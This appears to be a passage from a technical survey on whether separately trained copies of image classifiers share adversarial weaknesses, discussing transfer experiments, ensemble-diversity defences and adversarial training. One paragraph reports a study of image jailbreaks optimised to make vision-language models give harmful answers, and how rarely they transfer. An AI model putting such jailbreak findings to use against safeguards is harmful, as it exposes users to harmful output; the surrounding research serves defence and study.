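Waseda and colleagues proposed that different mistakes occur when networks use non-robust features differently. An altered picture of a cat may contain faint dog patterns and faint frog patterns, and one copy may give more weight to the dog patterns and the other to the frog patterns. To test this, they looked for a single perturbation that makes network $F_1$ answer $y_1$ and network $F_2$ answer $y_2$, with both labels drawn at random:

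$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_2 < \epsilon}\; J(F_1, x', y_1) + J(F_2, x', y_2)$$

They then ran the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues twice on the same altered images, training one new network with the labels $y_1$ and another with the labels $y_2$. They tested both on ordinary images with the correct labels, where guessing would score 10%. The table gives the results for attacked pairs with the same architecture and initial weights. The new networks here are VGG-16 networks with batch normalisation.

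| Attacked pair | Images on which both copies gave their chosen labels | Accuracy after training on $y_1$ | Accuracy after training on $y_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 92.0% | 54.1% | 58.9% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 99.2% | 68.8% | 73.1% |
| ResNet-18, STL-10 | 99.0% | 20.1% | 32.4% |
| VGG-16, STL-10 | 99.2% | 51.8% | 52.2% |

New ResNet-18 networks gave broadly similar results, except for one that reached only 11.0%, compared with 73.1% for the VGG-16 network trained on the same images.

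The first column shows what an attacker can achieve. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation with a Euclidean length of at most 1 was enough to make two nearly identical networks give two arbitrary wrong answers on almost every image. Like Nakkiran's attack, this result doesn't show what ordinary attacks do.

The other columns show that the perturbations contain useful patterns of both classes. Waseda and colleagues concluded that the two copies use non-robust features differently, and that randomness in the weight updates is enough to cause the difference. The first claim goes somewhat further than the experiment, because both copies might respond equally to the patterns of both classes, with a small change that exploits chance details of each network's weights determining the answer. The retrained networks would still learn the patterns of both classes. Showing the same images to a third copy would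 help distinguish these explanations. If it mostly answered $y_1$ or $y_2$, about equally often, the copies would share the patterns and only the effect of the small change would be specific to each copy. The paper reports no such test.

This doesn't conflict with Nakkiran's result, because his attack had to avoid patterns that other copies use and the two-label attack does not.

A linear example in the paper's appendix shows that the proposed mechanism is at least possible. Suppose each input has 1,000 measurements, each centred on $+0.11$ or $-0.11$ depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1. One classifier weights them 1, 2, ..., 1,000, and another uses the same weights in reverse order. Both are right more than 99% of the time, and the cosine between their weights is about 0.5. If an attacker moves the first 500 measurements by 0.22 towards the other class, the first classifier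 still gets about 93% of inputs right, but the second gets only about 7% right. The accuracies differ only because the classifiers give different weights to the same features.

If this account is right, attacking several networks at once should favour the patterns they have in common. Waseda and colleagues made 5,000 targeted examples on ResNet-18 and another 5,000 on ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 together, then tested both sets on VGG-16. Adding the second source cut different mistakes from 250 to 216 and raised same mistakes from 426 to 842. The combined attack also fooled ResNet-18 on fewer images, 3,012 compared with 4,586, and different mistakes rose slightly as a share of those images, from 5.5% to 7.2%. The increase in same mistakes from 63% to 80% of VGG-16's errors is the clearer result.

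### Agreement over whole regions

Adversarial examples test two networks only at points that an attacker has chosen. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, compared networks across large areas of input space. They took three random CIFAR-10 images, drew the flat plane that passes through all three, and recorded the label each network gave at 2,500 points on it. The reproducibility score of two networks is the share of points at which their labels agree, averaged over 500 such planes:

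$$R(\theta_1,\theta_2) = \mathbb{E}_{T}\left[\frac{|\{x \in S_T : f(x;\theta_1) = f(x;\theta_2)\}|}{|S_T|}\right]$$

Here $S_T$ is the set of points on the plane through the three images $T$, and $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the two sets of weights. These are the scores for separately trained runs of the same architecture:

| Architecture | Adam | SGD | SGD with sharpness-aware minimisation | Test accuracy with SGD |
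|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 79.8% | 83.7% | 87.2% | 95.3% |
| VGG-19 | 81.2% | 80.9% | 84.2% | 93.1% |
| Vision transformer | 69.6% | 75.1% | 75.2% | 75.5% |
| MLP-Mixer | 67.8% | 66.5% | 68.1% | 82.0% |

Accuracy raises the reproducibility score, because two accurate networks must agree near each of the three images, but it isn't the only thing that determines it. The MLP-Mixer, which processes image patches without convolutions or attention, was more accurate than the vision transformer but less reproducible. The convolutional architectures had similar decision regions even when their designs differed, but the regions of the vision transformer, the MLP-Mixer and a fully connected network differed from theirs and from one another.

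Among convolutional networks, wider ones were more reproducible. The widest, a residual network 30 times the standard width, had the highest score in the study. This fits the finding of Mądry and colleagues that PGD examples transferred more often between their wide CIFAR-10 networks than between their small ones. It also fits the kernel theory, in which the effect of the seed shrinks as width grows.

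Somepalli and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-18 from 1 to 64 filters wide, where 64 is the standard width. Agreement between seeds was high for very narrow and very wide networks but dropped sharply at a width of about 10, where the network can only just fit its training data. The drop was much larger when 20% of the training images had random wrong labels. At that width the decision regions broke up into many small fragments, which differed from run to run. They found a similar curve when they fixed the initial weights and varied only the random sampling of the training data.

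All the runs used the same wrong labels, so the results are relevant to Nakkiran's suggestion that fitting wrong labels makes a network fragile. Networks that can barely fit the wrong labels fit them differently in each run. Much wider networks fit nearly all of them, with smoother decision boundaries that vary less between runs.

Region agreement is a poor guide to adversarial transfer, however. Training ResNet-18 with Adam instead of SGD lowered the reproducibility score from 83.7% to 79.8%, but Ravikumar and colleagues found that the same switch raised the PGD transfer rate between copies by about eight points. One reason may be that the score measures agreement at too coarse a scale. The Euclidean distance between two random CIFAR-10 images is usually just under 20, so neighbouring points on a 50-by-50 grid are roughly 0.5 apart, which is as far as some attacks move an image in total.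 The planes also run between real images, while an adversarial perturbation usually points in a different direction.

### Perturbing the image or the internal representation

Copies can agree closely on what they compute and still compute it in different ways. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, used this fact to predict which attacks transfer. They wrote a network as $f(x) = w^\top\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its internal representation of the input and $w$ is the list of weights that turns this into an output. A second network stores the same information in another arrangement, given by an invertible matrix $Q$:

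$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^\top w$$

The matrix $Q$ cancels when the second network's output weights multiply its internal representation, so both networks give the same output for every input. Any change to the input therefore has the same effect on both. But the same change $\delta$ to their internal representations can affect them differently, because it shifts the first network's output by $w^\top\delta$ and the second's by $w^\top Q\,\delta$.

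In the simplest case, the two networks differ by a swap of two hidden units. If the first network reads its output from unit 1 and the second reads it from unit 2, lowering unit 1 damages the first network but doesn't affect the second. If they differ by a random rotation or reflection in $H$ dimensions, the effect on the second network, as a fraction of the effect on the first, has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt H$. With 512 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 4%, and the change pushes the second network in the opposite direction half the time.

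Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different seeds, all with about 95% accuracy. They then looked for a single perturbation that would make a network classify 20 images of one class as another class they had chosen. Perturbations of the images worked almost as well on the other copies as on the networks they were made on. Perturbations of the activations at an inner layer worked on the source network but transferred far less. Of these, the ones at the first layer they tried transferred best, perhaps because the copies differ least there.

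The image perturbations were large, with $\ell_\infty$ budgets from 0.25 to 1.0. If those figures refer to pixels on the 0-to-1 scale, even the smallest is eight times the usual 8/255, and the largest would let an attacker replace the image entirely. The size of the perturbations may partly explain the high transfer rate for images. It is more informative that the internal attacks failed to transfer, because they did fool their source.

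Gupta and colleagues wanted to explain why adversarial images rarely transfer between vision-language models, which take images and text and respond in text. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 of these models with images optimised to make a model give harmful answers. The images worked on the attacked models but hardly ever on others. Transfer was partial between models that had started from identical weights and differed only in some extra training data. In that case, the images raised the harmfulness score from about 15% to 40–60% on the other models, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked one.

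Gupta and colleagues attribute the failures to how these models take in images. They argue that text is an input the underlying language models share, while an image acts more like a change to one model's own activations. This is plausible, but an image is also an input to the whole system, so the distinction depends on what counts as the model. Transfer seems to depend on whether training has taught two models to respond alike to a given kind of change. Copies of an image classifier learn to respond alike to pixel changes because they train on the same sort of photographs, but nothing in ordinary training makes their hidden units correspond.

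The copies' shared weakness therefore lies in the function from pixels to labels, and it can persist even when the network's internals are completely rearranged. Stevinson and colleagues' theorem about rotated features shows the same for small networks. So we can't tell from the poor transfer of an attack on hidden activations whether two copies are vulnerable to the same altered image.

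## Whether copies can be trained to have different weaknesses

Several research groups have tried to train accurate copies of a network on the same images but with different weaknesses. Success would show that the data alone does not determine a network's weaknesses, but most of the groups wanted to build defences. An attacker who knows one copy gains little if the deployed copy has other weaknesses, and copies that vote together are hard to fool if no single perturbation works on most of them. The main studies date from 2018 to 2021 and measured transfer on images of at most 32 by 32 pixels.

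### Keeping some copies secret

The simplest defence is to train copies that differ only in their random starting weights. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2018), in *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness*, trained pools of 10, 20 and 50 such networks. They gave the attacker one randomly chosen network and classified the adversarial examples with a second random pick from the pool. They mainly used Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack, with the confidence setting $\kappa$ between 0 and 20. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a pool of ten networks, each about 84% accurate on clean images.

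| Attack confidence | Average perturbation length | Attacked network | Network drawn from the pool | Attacked network with noise added to its weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.0% | 81.6% | 69.7% |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.0% | 78.9% | 8.9% |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.0% | 72.9% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 1.15 | 0.1% | 58.9% | 7.1% |

The last column comes from a second defence, which adds a little random noise to the attacked network's own weights. The noisy network must have nearly the same weaknesses as the original, yet it classified 69.7% of the confidence-0 examples correctly. A tiny shift of the decision boundary is enough to make these examples fail, so the 81.6% is not evidence that the copies have different weaknesses. The confidence-5 row is more informative, because the noise no longer helped but the other copies still did well. Even in that row, the perturbations were only about a third as long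 as the PGD perturbations that Ravikumar and colleagues used on CIFAR-10.

On MNIST, accuracy under the same attack fell from 96.4% at confidence 0 to 52.9% at confidence 20, and on German traffic signs it fell from 73.5% to 41.7%. Some of the averages understate a different copy's accuracy, because the second random choice sometimes picked the attacked network itself. For untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 at confidence 0, Zhou and colleagues report an accuracy of 72.9% with a standard deviation of 24.3 points over ten repeats. Nine repeats at 81% and one at zero would give the same figures.

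The evaluation also included PGD, but this version of the attack was weak. With a perturbation budget of 0.03, it left the attacked CIFAR-10 network with 43.5% accuracy, so the pool's 71.7% accuracy is hard to interpret.

To explain why traffic signs gave the worst results, Zhou and colleagues measured how much the weights varied across each pool and found less variation for traffic signs than for the other two datasets. Weight variation is a doubtful measure of how different the networks are, since networks with very different weights can compute the same function. They also argued that an attacker would gain little by training several substitutes, but the later study of Google's file-type classifier contradicts this.

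### Training each copy on the others' weaknesses

In *DVERGE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained copies to have different weaknesses. Their method starts with several ordinarily trained copies and repeats two steps.

In the first step, it draws two training images at random, $x$ with label $y$ and $x_s$ with label $y_s$. For each copy $f_j$ it alters $x_s$ within a budget $\epsilon$ until a randomly chosen layer $l$ of that copy responds to it much as it does to $x$:

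$$x'_j = \arg\min_z \|f_j^l(z) - f_j^l(x)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z - x_s\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The altered image still looks like $x_s$, but copy $j$ tends to label it $y$. Ilyas and colleagues used a similar construction in their experiment on robust training data.

In the second step, every copy learns to give the visible label to the images made on all the others:

$$\min_{f_i}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j \ne i} \mathcal{L}_{f_i}(x'_j,\, y_s)\Big]$$

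Here $\mathcal{L}_{f_i}$ is the loss of copy $i$. Yang and colleagues first considered raising copy $i$'s loss on the label $y$, but that loss has no upper limit, so training could diverge. They instead lowered the loss on $y_s$, which serves the same purpose and also teaches the copy to classify. Unlike a network in adversarial training, each copy learns only from attacks on the others, so it can keep non-robust features of its own.

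They tested the method on ResNet-20 networks and CIFAR-10. With three copies and a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255), only 3–6% of the examples that fooled one copy also fooled another. The rate was 60–70% under ADP, an earlier method that makes the copies disagree about the wrong labels. Examples transfer at least as often between ordinary copies. At nearly the same budget, Ravikumar and colleagues measured a rate of 89.9% between ordinary ResNet18 copies, and a group of three ordinary ResNet-20s that average their outputs had 0% accuracy against examples made on other ordinary groups.

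DVERGE lowered clean accuracy by 2.0 to 3.3 percentage points. Ordinary groups of three, five and eight copies scored 93.9%, 93.9% and 94.4%, while the DVERGE groups scored 91.3%, 91.9% and 91.1%. Each copy on its own may have lost more, because these scores are for whole groups and averaging usually raises accuracy. Training three copies took 10.5 hours with DVERGE, compared with one hour for ordinary training.

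Adding copies made the group harder to fool with examples generated on ordinary networks. At a perturbation budget of 0.03, its accuracy was 51.0% with three copies, 55.0% with five and 65.0% with eight. But some pairs of copies still shared weaknesses. In one group of five, which Yang and colleagues had trained with a larger $\epsilon$, 79% of the examples from the second copy fooled the fourth, and 48% of those from the fourth fooled the second. They did not explain this. The data and architecture may allow only a limited number of separate weaknesses, but a flaw in the optimisation would produce the same result.

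### Why perpendicular gradients are not enough

A more obvious way to separate two copies is to make their gradients perpendicular, since in the linear model a perturbation along one gradient then has no effect on the other copy. *TRS* shows why this can fail. A network is $\beta$-smooth if its loss gradient changes by at most $\beta$ for each unit of distance the input moves. For a perturbation $\delta$, the loss $\ell_G$ of the target then obeys

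$$\ell_G(x+\delta) - \ell_G(x) \le \nabla \ell_G(x)^\top \delta + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2$$

If $\delta$ follows the source's gradient and the two gradients are perpendicular, the first term on the right is zero. Any transfer must then come from the second term, which is small only if the network is smooth.

Suppose the two gradients are perpendicular at the original image, and that both gradients and the perturbation have length 1. With $\beta = 0.2$, the perturbation raises the source's loss by at least 0.9 and the target's by at most 0.1. With $\beta = 2$, the target's loss could rise by 1, as much as the source's would if it were perfectly linear.

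Smoothness can also increase transfer. *TRS* proves a lower bound on the rate at which targeted attacks transfer, of the form

$$C - k\sqrt{1 - S}$$

where $S$ is the smallest cosine between the two loss gradients over all inputs, and $C$ and $k$ are positive and depend on the networks' accuracy and smoothness and on the attack. The smoother the networks, the stronger the bound. Two smooth networks with aligned gradients must therefore share weaknesses, while two smooth networks with perpendicular gradients mostly can't.

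The TRS training method penalises both similar gradients and a lack of smoothness. The TRS paper reports that groups of copies trained this way resisted eight white-box attacks better than six other kinds of group, including those trained with DVERGE, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. This result doesn't by itself show that the copies have different weaknesses, because a smoother network may also be harder to fool on its own.

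Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021), in *'What's in the box?!'*, found the same problem by experiment. When they trained three CIFAR-10 networks with a penalty on the angle alone, accuracy on each other's adversarial examples rose to 30–40% within a few epochs and then fell to 21%, even though the angle penalty kept improving. They too suggest that the loss is not linear enough for the angle at one point to determine whether adversarial examples transfer.

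### Adversarially disjoint models

Abdelnabi and Fritz therefore penalised transfer directly. They call the resulting networks adversarially disjoint. Their plan was to give different users different networks, so that breaking one would not break the rest. All the networks are PreAct ResNet18s, and they train together on a weighted sum of four losses. The first is the usual classification loss. The second is the sum of the cosines between each pair of gradients. The third grows whenever a step along network $j$'s gradient raises the loss $L_i$ of network $i$:

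$$\sum_i \sum_{j \ne i} \max\big(L_i(x + \epsilon_1 \nabla_x L_j,\, y) - L_i(x, y),\; 0\big)$$

The fourth term has the same form, with $\epsilon_2 \tanh(\nabla_x L_j)$ as the step. Since tanh smoothly approximates the sign function, this term imitates FGSM. The classification loss has weight 1 and the other terms 0.5 each. The best results came from dropping the angle term after about eight epochs.

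| Networks in the set | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on the others' FGSM examples | On their 20-step PGD examples | On their high-confidence Carlini-Wagner examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94.1% | 98.6% | 95.8% | 89.5% |
| 5 | 93.7% | 98.3% | 93.8% | 79.7% |
| 8 | 93.5% | 97.5% | 89.9% | 79.1% |

An ordinary network of this kind had 94.1% clean accuracy, so the drop was at most 0.6 points, even with eight networks. The ordinary copies trained by Mądry and colleagues were at most 6.6% accurate under PGD at the same perturbation budget.

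Adding networks weakened the separation and made the results less even. With eight networks, accuracy on high-confidence examples had a standard deviation of 18.6 points across pairs. Penalising every pair at once stopped working at five networks, where clean accuracy fell to 91.3%. Freezing four trained networks and adding a fifth did no better. Abdelnabi and Fritz avoided this problem by sampling three networks at each training step.

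The accuracies in the FGSM column look suspiciously high because they exceed those on clean images, which suggests that the perturbations help the other networks. Each training perturbation comes from the gradient of the loss for the correct label, so a network may learn to infer the label from the perturbation, which is known as label leaking. Two other results also suggest this. Taking a random step before FGSM normally weakens the attack, but here it lowered the other networks' accuracy, from 98.6% to 95.8% in the set of three. Examples made on several networks at once should transfer better, but in the set of four, one network's accuracy rose from 95.1% on examples made on one other network to 98.4% on examples made on all three others.

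The high-confidence Carlini-Wagner attack resembles the training perturbations less, so its figures are a more reliable measure of how different the networks are. They are still far above those of ordinary copies. DVERGE does not have this problem, because each copy learns the label of an image drawn independently of the one that shapes the perturbation.

### Subnetworks of one random network

Copies can differ without any weight training. In *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2021) left a network's random weights unchanged and searched for a subset to keep, setting the rest to zero. They chose the subset with which the network best classified adversarial examples made during the search. A ResNet18 that kept 20% of its random weights reached 79.3% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48.1% under a white-box PGD attack with a budget of 8/255. Both figures were within 2.5 percentage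 points of those for an adversarially trained ResNet18.

One study found that adversarial examples transferred poorly between subnetworks that kept different shares of the same random weights. The resulting defence picks one of six subnetworks at random for each input. Accuracy under PGD was 63.9% when the attacker also picked a subnetwork at random, so the two choices matched one time in six. If the subnetworks' white-box accuracy averages about 48%, their accuracy on each other's examples must be about 67%, compared with 77.5% on clean images. A transferred attack would then reduce accuracy by only about a third as much as a white-box attack.

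Subnetworks from different random networks gave nearly the same result. When both subnetworks kept 20% of their weights, the transferred attack reduced accuracy to 68.2%. This drop was again about a third as large as the drop from the white-box attack. Drawing the subnetworks from the same starting weights therefore had little visible effect on how many weaknesses they shared.

The experiment shows that networks can share starting weights without sharing weaknesses, but it is weaker evidence about networks trained in the usual way. The search uses adversarial examples, so the subnetworks are robust to begin with, and subnetworks that keep 5% and 30% of the weights differ in layout as well as by chance.

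### Larger budgets and better-informed attackers

Transfer stays low only while perturbations are small. Yang and colleagues measured this by making 30 adversarial versions of each image and counting the image as correct only if the group of networks classified all 30 correctly. They repeated the test with an attacker who knows the defence and trains a separate group with the same method.

| Group under attack | Examples made on | Budget 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
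|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 ordinary copies | Ordinary groups | 9.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 DVERGE copies | Ordinary groups | 83.2% | 51.0% | 15.8% | 1.5% |
| 3 DVERGE copies | Other DVERGE groups | 75.4% | 23.8% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| 8 DVERGE copies | Ordinary groups | 85.2% | 65.0% | 34.9% | 11.2% |
| 8 DVERGE copies | Other DVERGE groups | 77.7% | 32.0% | 3.8% | 0.2% |

At a perturbation size of 0.03, both groups were roughly half as accurate when the attacker knew the defence. This implies that two DVERGE groups from separate runs share more weaknesses with each other than with ordinary networks, so the weaknesses that remain after DVERGE training are not accidents of one run.

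The disjoint networks stayed more accurate under larger budgets. At 0.117, almost four times the usual budget, average accuracy under 100-step PGD was 45.9% for the set of five and 43.0% for the set of seven. But Abdelnabi and Fritz assumed an attacker who has one or more of the deployed networks but not the training data. They did not test examples made on an ordinary network or on a second set trained in the same way, and the DVERGE results suggest that a second set would be the harder test.

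The random subnetworks also lost part of their advantage. Attacks that took all six into account lowered accuracy from 63.9% to 57.6%. Under Auto-Attack, a standard collection of strong attacks, the defence scored 51.9%, compared with 46.4% for an adversarially trained ResNet18. This 5.5-point lead was down from 13.7 points under PGD.

### Different features or hidden gradients

Low transfer might not mean that the copies have different weaknesses. A defence can leave a network just as fragile but make its gradient useless to an attacker, for example by making it very small or erratic. Attacks that use this gradient then fail or produce poor examples, few of which transfer. One sign of this is a network that resists white-box attacks better than transferred ones. Yang and colleagues found this sign in ADP, which had 4.9% accuracy under white-box attack and only 0.4% under transferred attack,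 with eight copies and a budget of 0.02.

The disjoint networks and DVERGE don't show this sign. PGD reduced each disjoint network to 0% accuracy when it used that network's own gradient, so the examples that failed to transfer were strong. White-box attacks also did more damage to the DVERGE groups than transferred attacks at almost every budget. Increasing the attack steps from 50 to 1,000 changed the white-box accuracy by at most about one percentage point.

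A less obvious possibility is that the copies still share a weakness but their gradients no longer lead to it. Attacking several copies at once is a way to look for one. A single perturbation with a budget of 0.031 reduced all four disjoint networks to 0.1% accuracy or less. Perturbations that fooled three of the four, however, left the remaining one with at least 96.9% accuracy in the two cases that Abdelnabi and Fritz list. A common weakness should have shown up there too, so the perturbation that fooled all four was probably a sum of separate ones. (Label leaking may have raised the 96.9%.)

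If copies have separate weaknesses, a group's robustness should also grow with its size. In the linear model, the average of $n$ gradients with no shared part has length $1/\sqrt n$, so an attacker needs a perturbation about $\sqrt n$ times as long. If all the gradients are the same, extra copies add nothing. In the white-box tests, three DVERGE copies had 37.4% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.01. Interpolation between the published budgets suggests that eight copies had the same accuracy at about 0.016. That budget is 1.6 times as large, which matches the predicted ratio of $\sqrt{8/3}$. Groups of three and eight ordinary copies scored 1.1% and 2.8% at 0.01. The agreement is partly luck, since the two DVERGE groups had different training budgets, but it would be hard to explain if the copies still had the same weaknesses.

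The strong form of the data view therefore does not hold on these datasets. Copies with the same architecture and training set can keep an accuracy of 91–94% even when few of the perturbations that ordinary attacks find for one copy also fool another. The results are still consistent with a weaker form, in which the data contain more useful non-robust features than any one network needs, and ordinary training leads every copy to use much the same ones. That would explain why training the copies to have different weaknesses reduces their accuracy so little.

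With a smaller training budget of 0.03, DVERGE had already cut transfer among three copies to 8–10%, but the group's accuracy against examples made on ordinary networks was only 4.2%. This could happen if an ordinary network relied equally on three patterns and each DVERGE copy relied on a different one of them. The copies' gradients would then be perpendicular to one another, but the ordinary network's gradient would have a cosine of 0.58 with each. An attack on the ordinary network would damage all three copies, while an attack on one copy would not affect the other two.

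Repeating the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues on each separated copy would test this more directly. If the new networks trained on the relabelled images all learned to classify ordinary photographs, the copies would be using different features that are all useful for that task. If none of them did, the training would have replaced a shared weakness with weaknesses specific to each copy, like those Nakkiran found. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Abdelnabi and Fritz ran this test.

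## Whether adversarial training makes copies share more or less

Methods such as DVERGE push copies apart on purpose. Adversarial training instead gives every copy the same extra task, which is to classify the worst perturbation of each training image:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ are the weights, $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations and $J$ is the loss. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so training usually approximates it with a few PGD steps against the current weights.

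On the data view, non-robust features stop being useful during adversarial training because the attack reverses them at every step. Copies should therefore lose the weakness they shared, but they should still rely on the same robust features, so a perturbation large enough to change those should fool all of them. On the learning view, the stricter task leaves fewer solutions, so separate runs should end up more alike. On the single-model view, the weaknesses that remain are mostly accidents of each run, so few of them should transfer.

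### Copies trained on PGD examples

Mądry and colleagues trained their small and wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 against seven-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. They then attacked each network with examples generated on that network and on a copy that started from different initial weights. The table gives each network's accuracy under both attacks.

| Network | No attack | FGSM, own | FGSM, copy's | PGD, own | PGD, copy's |
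|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 79.4% | 51.7% | 60.2% | 47.1% | 57.7% |
| Wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 67.0% | 50.0% | 64.2% |

Mądry and colleagues concluded that training against a stronger attack lowers transfer, since naturally trained copies kept at most 6.6% accuracy under each other's PGD examples. Such training clearly reduces the danger to the target, but much of the remaining weakness is common to both copies. After adversarial training, the copy's PGD examples lowered the wide network's accuracy by 23.1 points, while the network's own examples lowered it by 37.3. The transferred attack therefore did 62% as much damage on the wide network, and the figure for the small network is 67%.

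A variant that runs PGD on Carlini and Wagner's loss transferred much worse. The wide network's accuracy was 46.8% when the attack used that network's own gradient and 78.7% when it used the copy's. This is probably because the variant has no confidence margin, so it stops near the source network's decision boundary.

Mądry and colleagues also concluded that wider networks are less vulnerable to transfer, because the wide network had 64.2% accuracy on its copy's adversarial examples and the small one had 57.7%. However, the wide network was also 7.9 points more accurate on clean images, and its accuracy fell slightly more from clean images to its copy's examples (23.1 points against 21.7).

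The pairs that mix the two kinds of training are more informative. These are the accuracies of wide networks under PGD examples made on a separately trained wide network:

| Source | Naturally trained target (95.2% clean) | PGD-trained target (87.3% clean) |
|---|---|---|
| Naturally trained | 0.0% | 86.0% |
| PGD-trained | 79.7% | 64.2% |

Examples from a PGD-trained source lower the PGD-trained target's accuracy by 23.1 points but the naturally trained target's by only 15.5, even though the naturally trained target is much more fragile. Adversarial training must therefore have changed which perturbations the copies are sensitive to, as well as making them harder to fool. This fits the data view, with naturally trained copies sharing one set of features and PGD-trained copies another. Mądry and colleagues noted that PGD training protects a network against examples from every kind of source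 except another PGD-trained network.

### Gradients that stop agreeing

Their more direct evidence that adversarial training makes copies share less comes from MNIST. They trained each network twice from different initial weights and measured the angle between the two copies' loss gradients on the same test image. With natural training, these gradients were somewhat correlated, while gradients for unrelated images were not. After adversarial training with a perturbation budget of 0.3, the copies' gradients were much less correlated, and the target classified many more of the transferred examples correctly.

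These networks were trained against FGSM, however, and FGSM training can produce a misleading gradient. On CIFAR-10, the wide FGSM-trained network had 95.1% accuracy under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD, so its gradient at the original image had become a poor guide to its weaknesses. Its copy had the same problem and the same weaknesses. FGSM examples made on one network left the other with 92.2% accuracy, while PGD examples left it with 0.0%. The MNIST networks may have behaved differently, but a fall in gradient correlation after FGSM training is weak evidence that copies have different weaknesses.

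The choice of training attack therefore matters, and PGD may have a flaw too. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard adversarial training perturbs each image separately, so two images can end up at adversarial points that they could have reached with less total movement by swapping destinations. One alternative it proposes is to train a single function that perturbs every image and whose form guarantees that no such swap would reduce the total movement. This function has to rely on patterns that recur across images, so training against it might remove more of what copies share than training against PGD does.

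### What robust copies have in common

Mądry and colleagues also examined two PGD-trained MNIST networks that differed only in their initial weights. Each used three of the 32 filters in its first layer, and each of those filters had a single non-zero weight, so the layer acted as a set of brightness thresholds of the form $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x - \beta)$. For example, with $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$ and a budget of 0.3, no allowed change to a pixel darker than 0.2 affects the filter's output. The two networks also adjusted their output layers in nearly the same way, making some classes harder to predict than others, while the naturally trained network showed neither the thresholds nor this adjustment.

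Two runs had found the same solution, as the learning view implies, but only about a third of the accuracy loss transferred between them. The strongest attack, with 100 steps and 20 restarts, lowered accuracy from 98.8% to 89.3% when it used the network's own gradient and to 95.7% when it used the copy's.

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, tested whether copies ignore the same changes to an image. They started from random pixels and altered them until network $m_1$ represented the result $x'$ in nearly the same way as a real image $x$. They then measured how similarly a second network $m_2$ represented $x$ and $x'$:

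$$\mathrm{STIR}(m_2 \mid m_1) = \mathrm{CKA}\big(m_2(X),\, m_2(X')\big)$$

$X$ and $X'$ are the sets of original and altered images, and the score is an average over several such sets. CKA is a standard measure of how similar two sets of internal representations are, and its maximum is 1. The copies were ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different initial weights. Each cell has two figures, one with each copy as $m_1$.

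| Measure | Naturally trained copies | Adversarially trained copies |
|---|---|---|
| CKA between the copies on ordinary images | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| STIR | 0.61, 0.56 | 0.93, 0.94 |
| Images in $X'$ that both copies label alike | 52%, 35% | 89%, 90% |
| STIR on images chosen to separate the copies | 0.09, 0.06 | 0.10, 0.08 |

Adversarial training made the copies much more alike in which input changes they ignore, although the ordinary similarity index moved slightly the other way. This is the clearest evidence on copies, because the networks in each pair differ only in their initial weights. It does not measure transfer directly, because two networks that ignore the same changes can still respond differently to the others.

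The last row shows that even adversarially trained copies are not identical. When the search also pushed $m_2$'s representations of $x$ and $x'$ apart, it found pairs of inputs that one copy represented almost the same way and the other represented very differently. The search started from noise and had no perturbation budget, so it doesn't show whether such differences exist close to real images.

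Similar results exist for networks of different architectures. *If you've trained one you've trained them all* (2022) reported that naturally trained architectures are less alike than researchers had believed, but become more alike as they become more robust. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, repeated the comparison with four similarity indices and three datasets. With images altered by a method much like Nanda and colleagues', similarity rose with robustness on all three datasets. With ordinary images, it rose on ImageNet, but not consistently on CIFAR-10 or a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

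They also found that robust networks gave ordinary images the same label less often than natural networks did. The disagreement seems to arise in the last layer. When Klabunde and colleagues replaced that layer in the most robust ImageNet networks and trained only the new one, the networks agreed more often than either the original robust networks or the natural ones, except in pairs that included a poorly performing ResNet18. So robust networks can rely on much the same parts of an image and still label borderline cases differently.

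### Robust networks as sources

An attacker can choose how to train the substitute, and a little adversarial training makes it much more useful. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) made targeted examples with a perturbation budget of 16/255 on ResNet50 networks adversarially trained against perturbations of different Euclidean lengths, then tested them on other ImageNet networks. The table gives the share of examples that a naturally trained target classified as the chosen wrong label.

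| Length the source resists | VGG16 | ResNet50V2 | Vision transformer | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (natural training) | 40.0% | 15.3% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 78.8% | 64.5% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 62.4% | 59.5% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

CLIP is a network trained to match images with text. ResNet50V2, a revised version of the source's design, is the closest of the four to a copy.

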